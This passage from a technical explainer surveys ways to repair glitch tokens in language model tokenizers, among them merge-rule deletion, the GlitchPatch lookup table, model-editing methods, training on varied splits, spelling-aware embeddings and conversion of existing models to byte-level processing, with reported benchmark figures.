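The failure rate on altered text differs from the rate in ordinary use, which also depends on how often such text occurs. Suppose 1,000 independent messages with typos produce no failures, and 5% of real messages contain similar typos. Such typos then cause failures in at most about 0.3% × 5% = 0.015% of all messages, or 150 in a million.

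## Can the failures be repaired, or the tokenizer removed?

A developer who has traced a fault to the tokenizer can repair it at several points. The smallest repair changes only the tokens fed to a finished model. Larger repairs change the model's weights, training, or vocabulary, and require rebuilding and retesting more of the system.

### Deleting a merge rule

The obvious way to remove a bad token is to delete the merge rule that produces it. The tokenizer then stops one step earlier and outputs two smaller tokens, which probably appeared more often in the model's training data.

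However, other tokens may depend on the same rule. Suppose a model can't process "lo", one of the leftovers in the toy vocabulary, and a developer deletes the rule that joins "l" and "o". The token "low" can then no longer form, because its rule joins "lo" to "w". The word "lowest" changes from low, est to l, o, w, est, although the model processed "low" correctly.

Tang and colleagues report a case from Qwen3.8-27B, which mishandles the token "rastructure". The tokenizer also uses that token as an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure", which the model reads normally. When they deleted the rule for "rastructure", "Infrastructure" split into three tokens and the model failed the tests on it.

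They then deleted the rules for all the glitch tokens that their census had found in two models:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens repaired | 36.8% | 40.7% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Vocabulary failing before | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Vocabulary failing after | 18.9% | 12.7% |

In Llama, the deletions repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. Also deleting the rules for each token's two halves raised Qwen's repair rate to 44.2% but lowered Llama's to 33.1%, and it broke more normal tokens in both models.

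### Replacing bad tokens from a lookup table

GlitchPatch, the repair that Tang and colleagues developed after this experiment, leaves the merge rules alone. The tokenizer runs as usual, and a separate step then replaces each known glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same thing. If T is the tokenizer, R the replacement step and D the decoder, then for every text *x*

D(R(T(x))) = D(T(x))

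In the toy example, the table would replace 12 ("lo") with 0, 1 (l, o). The word "lowest" would still reach the model as 13, 11, because the tokenizer has already merged "lo" into "low", leaving no 12 to replace.

The hard part is choosing the replacement, since a long token can have dozens of possible splits. A program makes these choices in advance. For each glitch token, it goes through four steps:

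1. List the possible splits, using the same kind of arrow diagram as the program that counts tokenizations. Each piece must be a token that passed all three census tests (repeating, spelling and counting), but it needn't be one that BPE used to build the glitch token.
2. Estimate how often the model fails on each piece and on each pair of neighbouring pieces, and keep the eight most promising splits.
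3. Try those eight in full prompts. A split must pass three check tests, one for each census task. The program then scores it on 12 selection probes, which ask about the same three skills in other ways, such as spelling the string backwards.
4. Test the split with the best score on four calibration probes that played no part in choosing it. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up. (Trying one split after another until something passed would let some poor ones through by luck.)

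The score in step 3 is

U = N_fix / m − κ × N_reg / m₊ − λ × Δ / B

Here *m* is the number of selection probes and m₊ is the number the model passes with the original token. N_fix is the number of probes the split repairs, and N_reg is the number it breaks. Δ is the number of extra tokens, which can't exceed *B* = 8. Tang and colleagues set κ to 2 and λ to 0.02, and they reject any split that scores 0.05 or less.

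Suppose a model passes 4 of the 12 probes with the original token. One split adds two tokens, repairs seven probes and breaks one, so it scores 7/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.08. Another adds four tokens, repairs five probes and breaks none, so it scores 5/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 4/8 = 0.41. GlitchPatch chooses the second split, even though it leaves the model passing nine probes instead of ten, because it breaks none of the probes that passed before.

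If the model fails all 12 probes, m₊ is zero, the formula is undefined, and GlitchPatch keeps the original token. Some of the worst tokens so go unrepaired, but there are few of them. In Qwen3.8-27B, 95.0% of the 29,451 glitch tokens have at least one possible split, and GlitchPatch found an acceptable replacement for 94.8% when Tang and colleagues lowered the minimum score to zero. GlitchPatch can therefore have skipped at most about 60 tokens because the formula was undefined.

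Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, and the share of the vocabulary that failed the tests fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. Much of this improvement comes from choosing a split for each token individually. In three of the models, a table that always used the two pieces from the token's last merge repaired only 38–44%, and one that split every token into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%.

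The 85.10% figure may somewhat overstate the method's success, because the program chose its splits using the same three tasks as the final test, though worded differently. The improvement on practical tasks, described earlier, is a better guide to the method's value. The result also doesn't depend much on whether tokens are classed as glitch tokens because models can't count their letters, since GlitchPatch repaired 82.24% of the tokens that the models couldn't repeat.

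No normal token got worse in any of the models, because normal tokens aren't in the table and the model receives the same numbers for them as before. This guarantee doesn't cover requests that contain a listed glitch token, and two of the benchmark answers that changed after the repair went from right to wrong.

The lookup adds less than 0.1% to the average response time. Building the table took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 graphics chips, and the developer has to rebuild it whenever the model's weights or the tokenizer change, including after fine-tuning. A customer who can send only text can't install the table, so the provider has to do it. If the provider also re-encodes incoming tokens to remove unusual splits, it must apply the table after that step, or the re-encoding will undo the repair.

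### Changing the model instead

*GlitchProber*, one of three other methods that repair glitch tokens inside the model, works while the model is running. It uses a sample of tokens to measure how neurons in the later layers normally respond, then adjusts those that respond abnormally to a glitch token.

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, mixes the embedding-table rows of nearby normal tokens into a glitch token's row. It needs no training and doesn't slow the model down. But the neighbouring rows belong to strings with other spellings, so the mixture may capture roughly what the token means without capturing the letters the model needs to copy.

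The third method, from *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026), attaches small trained branches to the model, and a gate turns them on only for inputs that need them. The branches use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two thin tables of numbers and adds their product to a large table in the model. At rank 4, which Tang and colleagues used in their comparison, adjusting a table of 4,096 by 4,096 values requires training 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The branches add less than 0.1% to the model's size.

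Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on the same ten models. The last column gives accuracy on the practical tasks, which was 45.2% before any repair.

| Method | Repair rate in its own paper | Repair rate in the comparison | Normal tokens broken, of 1.58 million | Practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 50.06% | 24.63% | 382 | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | Not in the abstract | 58.39% | 182 | 51.9% |
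| GlitchCleaner | 86.88% | 70.73% | 713 | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 85.10% | 0 | 67.8% |

The comparison comes from the GlitchPatch paper, so it should be read with some caution. GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner both did worse in it than in their own papers, and the figure in GlitchCleaner's paper is slightly higher than GlitchPatch's. Those papers used other models, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the comparison was unfair. But the GlitchPatch researchers had to choose settings for competing methods, and they had more reason to tune their own carefully. This concern applies less to GlitchEdit, because its paper has the same lead authors as GlitchPatch's.

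The ranking is more believable than the exact gaps, because it was the same on the practical tasks and under all three definitions of a glitch token. It also makes sense that GlitchPatch does well at copying, since its replacement tokens spell out the string and the model has already learned them. The other methods leave the glitch token in the input and have to make up for what the model never learned about it.

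Each internal method broke at most 0.05% of normal tokens on average. Their larger drawback is that a company usually has to retest a model after changing its weights or the software that runs it, whereas a lookup table is easy to switch off.

### Training on many splits

A repair after training can only use what the model has already learned. During training, developers can train a model on the same text split into tokens in several ways. Steger and colleagues tried this at three stages.

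The first was pretraining, with a model of only 50 million parameters. Pretraining on random splits made the model better at questions about the letters in words, even when fine-tuning used ordinary splits. Its accuracy still fell as the test splits became finer, but using random splits in fine-tuning too made it much more robust.

Fine-tuning alone was enough for a larger model, a Llama with about a billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost 29.8% of its accuracy on randomly split questions. When it was fine-tuned on random splits instead, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely the researchers split the test questions. It was also much harder to mislead with the deliberately chosen splits described earlier.

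The third experiment kept the weights unchanged and put ten solved examples in the prompt. With normally split examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 83.8% of normally split letter questions and 72.3% of finely split ones. With randomly split examples, those figures rose to as much as 87.0% and 80.7%. Randomly splitting the examples made much less difference on general benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy on finely split questions rose from 51.2% to at most 51.8%.

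Varying how words are split during training might also prevent some glitch tokens, though Steger and colleagues don't test this. If the training program sometimes splits "lowest" into lo, w and est, the leftover token "lo" gets some training. This wouldn't work for " SolidGoldMagikarp" if the string never occurs in the training text, because there is nothing to split.

### Building the spelling into embeddings

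The model in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* keeps its tokenizer but receives each token's spelling along with its usual embedding. Besides the row for each token, the model has 256 new embeddings, one for each value of a byte. It combines them like this:

e = ½ × (e_token + e_spelling)

where e_spelling is a scaled sum of the embeddings of the token's first 16 bytes. Before adding them up, the model rotates each byte's embedding by an amount that depends on its position. Without the rotation, "low" and "owl" would have the same sum.

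This saves a lot of repeated learning. The word "apple" has 11 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary, with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, and an ordinary model has to learn the spelling of each one separately. With the new embeddings, all the entries with a lowercase "p" share what the model learns about that letter.

Rabe, Clymo and Dong, who developed the method, trained models of 44 to 816 million parameters with and without it, on the same text in the same order. The new embeddings saved about 8% of the computation needed to reach a given quality, and the saving didn't shrink as the models grew. These are the results on letter tasks for the largest pair:

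| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write a word backwards | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the spelling in its input, the model more than doubled its accuracy at counting but still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong. Lack of access to the letters was therefore only part of the problem for a model this small. Both models usually failed the last task by writing the word forwards.

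In one variant, the researchers removed the token embeddings and kept only the spelling. Its loss on ordinary text was 2.915, compared with 2.912 for the ordinary model and 2.897 for a model that used both. A model can evidently learn nearly as much from the first 16 bytes of each token as from a separate embedding for it.

That is encouraging for glitch tokens, because each byte's embedding is trained on every token that contains the byte. Even a token that never occurred in training would carry usable information about its letters. Its row in the output table would still be untrained, though, so the model might read the string correctly but have to write it in smaller pieces. The paper reports no tests on glitch tokens, and all its models learned the new embeddings from the start of training.

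### How byte-level models save computation

Removing the subword vocabulary gives the model every letter, but makes the input at least four times as long on average. Newer designs reduce the extra computation by grouping bytes inside the model. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern. A small network reads the bytes and groups them into patches. The main network, which does most of the computation, handles one patch at a time. Another small network then turns the result into predictions for single bytes.

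If "lowest" is split into the patches "low" and "est", the main network takes two steps for the word instead of six. It would take the same number with subword tokens, but the small networks still process all six letters.

Designs differ mainly in how they choose the patches. Some use a fixed number of bytes per patch. Others start a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, which is often the beginning of a word. *From Bytes to Ideas* groups bytes into words, then words into pairs, and finally into groups of up to four words. H-Nets learn where to put the boundaries during training, together with the rest of the model.

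Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, published in October 2026, reports that H-Nets needed up to three to five times less computation than models with an ordinary tokenizer in a controlled comparison. It also reports that a larger H-Net did better than an open-source model with 3 billion parameters while using a tenth of the computation and data. The controlled comparison is the better measure of what learned patches contribute, because the open-source model may differ in other ways, such as the quality of its training text.

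Another advantage of patches over tokens is that they don't need vocabulary entries. A developer can make tokens longer only by adding entries, and the model scores every entry each time it writes a token. For the 1-billion-parameter model that Minixhofer and colleagues tested, the added computation began to outweigh the benefit of longer tokens somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 entries. A byte-level model can use longer patches without this added computation, but its quality gradually declines as the patches get longer.

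### Converting an existing model to bytes

Until recently, anyone who wanted a byte-level model had to train one from scratch, which is expensive and discards the work already put into existing models. *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, published in *Nature* in October 2026, presents a method for converting existing models instead. The conversion takes less than 1% of the usual training, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from LMU Munich, one of the universities involved. The *Bolmo* preprint describes how the method works for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

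The researchers keep the model's main network and add small networks for reading and writing bytes. In the first stage of training, they freeze the main network and train the new parts to imitate the old tokenizer and embeddings. In the second stage, they train the whole model on about 39 billion tokens' worth of text so the main network can learn to use the new information.

One difficulty was getting the patches to match the old tokens. Olmo's tokenizer would make " Wor" a token in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!", so where a boundary belongs depends on what comes next. Earlier byte-level models placed boundaries using only the text so far. When reading a prompt, Bolmo also uses the next byte, which is enough to match the old boundaries more than 99% of the time. When generating text, it can't look ahead, so it predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends there. This doubles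 the number of possible outputs from 256 to 512, which is still far fewer than with a subword vocabulary.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Character tasks | 56.0% | 75.1% |
| Code, average score | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| HumanEval, first attempt | 49.0% | 40.6% |
| Math | 55.3% | 48.9% |
| Multiple-choice science | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| Writing speed | about 150 bytes per second | about 125 bytes per second |
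| Time to read 72,000 bytes | about 0.8 seconds | about 1 second |

Bolmo is much better at character tasks but generates text about 17% more slowly. Its higher average on code comes from tests that allow 16 attempts, but its first attempts are usually somewhat worse. Its drop in math scores is too large to dismiss. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between the models to the extra training, which also lowers a subword model's scores, rather than to the switch to bytes.

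Bolmo becomes faster than Olmo once its patches average about 6.6 bytes. These speeds are for one request at a time. Companies normally process many at once, and the software for doing that efficiently is less developed for byte-level models.

The conversion can also reuse instruction tuning. The researchers took the difference between the tuned and untuned versions of Olmo's main network and added it to Bolmo's:

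new Bolmo = Bolmo + (tuned Olmo − untuned Olmo)

This raised Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 31.1% to 67.4% with no further training, about the same as the tuned Olmo's 66.9%. The method doesn't work equally well for every model, because the main network has to remain compatible with byte-handling parts that never went through the tuning.

In the published study, the researchers also converted Qwen3 and Llama 3, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*. The report gives scores on character tasks of 78.1 for Bolmo and 54.3 for Olmo 3. The largest converted models have about 8 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

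Another approach is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's probabilities. *Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了* (henry, 2026) reports on a study by Meta and the University of Washington that converts those probabilities from tokens to bytes. If the large model gives "low" a probability of 0.6, "lo" 0.1 and "est" 0.3, the first byte is "l" with probability 0.7 and "e" with probability 0.3. After "lo", the next byte is "w" with probability 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86, and otherwise the token ends. The small model has about 256 probabilities to learn from at each step. With the Llama 3 vocabulary it would have 128,256, and developers usually save only the largest probabilities.

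The researchers predict, by extrapolating from smaller training runs, that byte-level distillation would with enough training reach an average accuracy 4 percentage points higher than the token version. Developers who only want byte or character probabilities don't need a new model, since *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* and *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* both give methods for computing them from an ordinary token-based model.

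### What bytes don't fix

A model that reads plain bytes avoids several of the failures completely. No username can become an untrained token, because the vocabulary has only 256 byte values and most are common. Each text has exactly one byte sequence, so nobody can send the model an unusual split. A prompt can't end partway through a multi-letter token either.

Converted models may not get all these benefits. Bolmo still has Olmo's embedding table, and for each byte it adds the row of the longest token that ends there. After reading l, o and w, a toy version would add the row for "low" to the embedding of the byte "w", even if that row were untrained. The first stage of training also teaches the new parts to imitate the old model, presumably including its mistakes. The second stage may correct them, but the preprint has no test for glitch tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues say the old table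 isn't strictly necessary and that a larger byte-reading network could generally do as well.

Seeing every letter also doesn't make a model good at working with letters. The three other byte-level models in the *Bolmo* comparison scored 47–49% on character tasks, below the subword model Olmo 3 at 56.0%. Yet the byte-level models in *Byte Language Models*, described earlier, spelled words almost perfectly. The results probably differ partly because the averages in *Bolmo* include harder tasks, such as swapping letters, which take more than knowing what the letters are.

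Training matters too. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that Olmo 3 had been trained on far more text than the other byte-level models. They also trained Bolmo on 75 million tokens of tasks like those in the test, though not on the test items themselves. Bolmo still did better when they trained Olmo 3 further on the same text, so this extra training doesn't explain Bolmo's whole lead. But a developer who switches to bytes without similar training shouldn't expect a gain of 19 points.

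Working on bytes does not generally protect a model against altered text. In *TokSuite*, the byte-level model lost about as much accuracy as a typical subword model, both overall and on styled characters. A Cyrillic "а" still has different bytes from the Latin "a" it resembles, and an invisible space still adds bytes that a reader can't see, so these inputs still need normalization or filtering. Chat systems also still need control tokens, with the same protection against forgery.

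UTF-8 itself favours some languages. A six-letter English word takes 6 bytes, but the word "Nepali" in its own script, also six characters, takes 18. Without patches, a byte-level model would need three times as many steps to read the Nepali word. Patches can reduce the difference by putting more bytes in each group, but Minixhofer and colleagues say it isn't clear how far this can make up for an encoding designed around the Latin alphabet.
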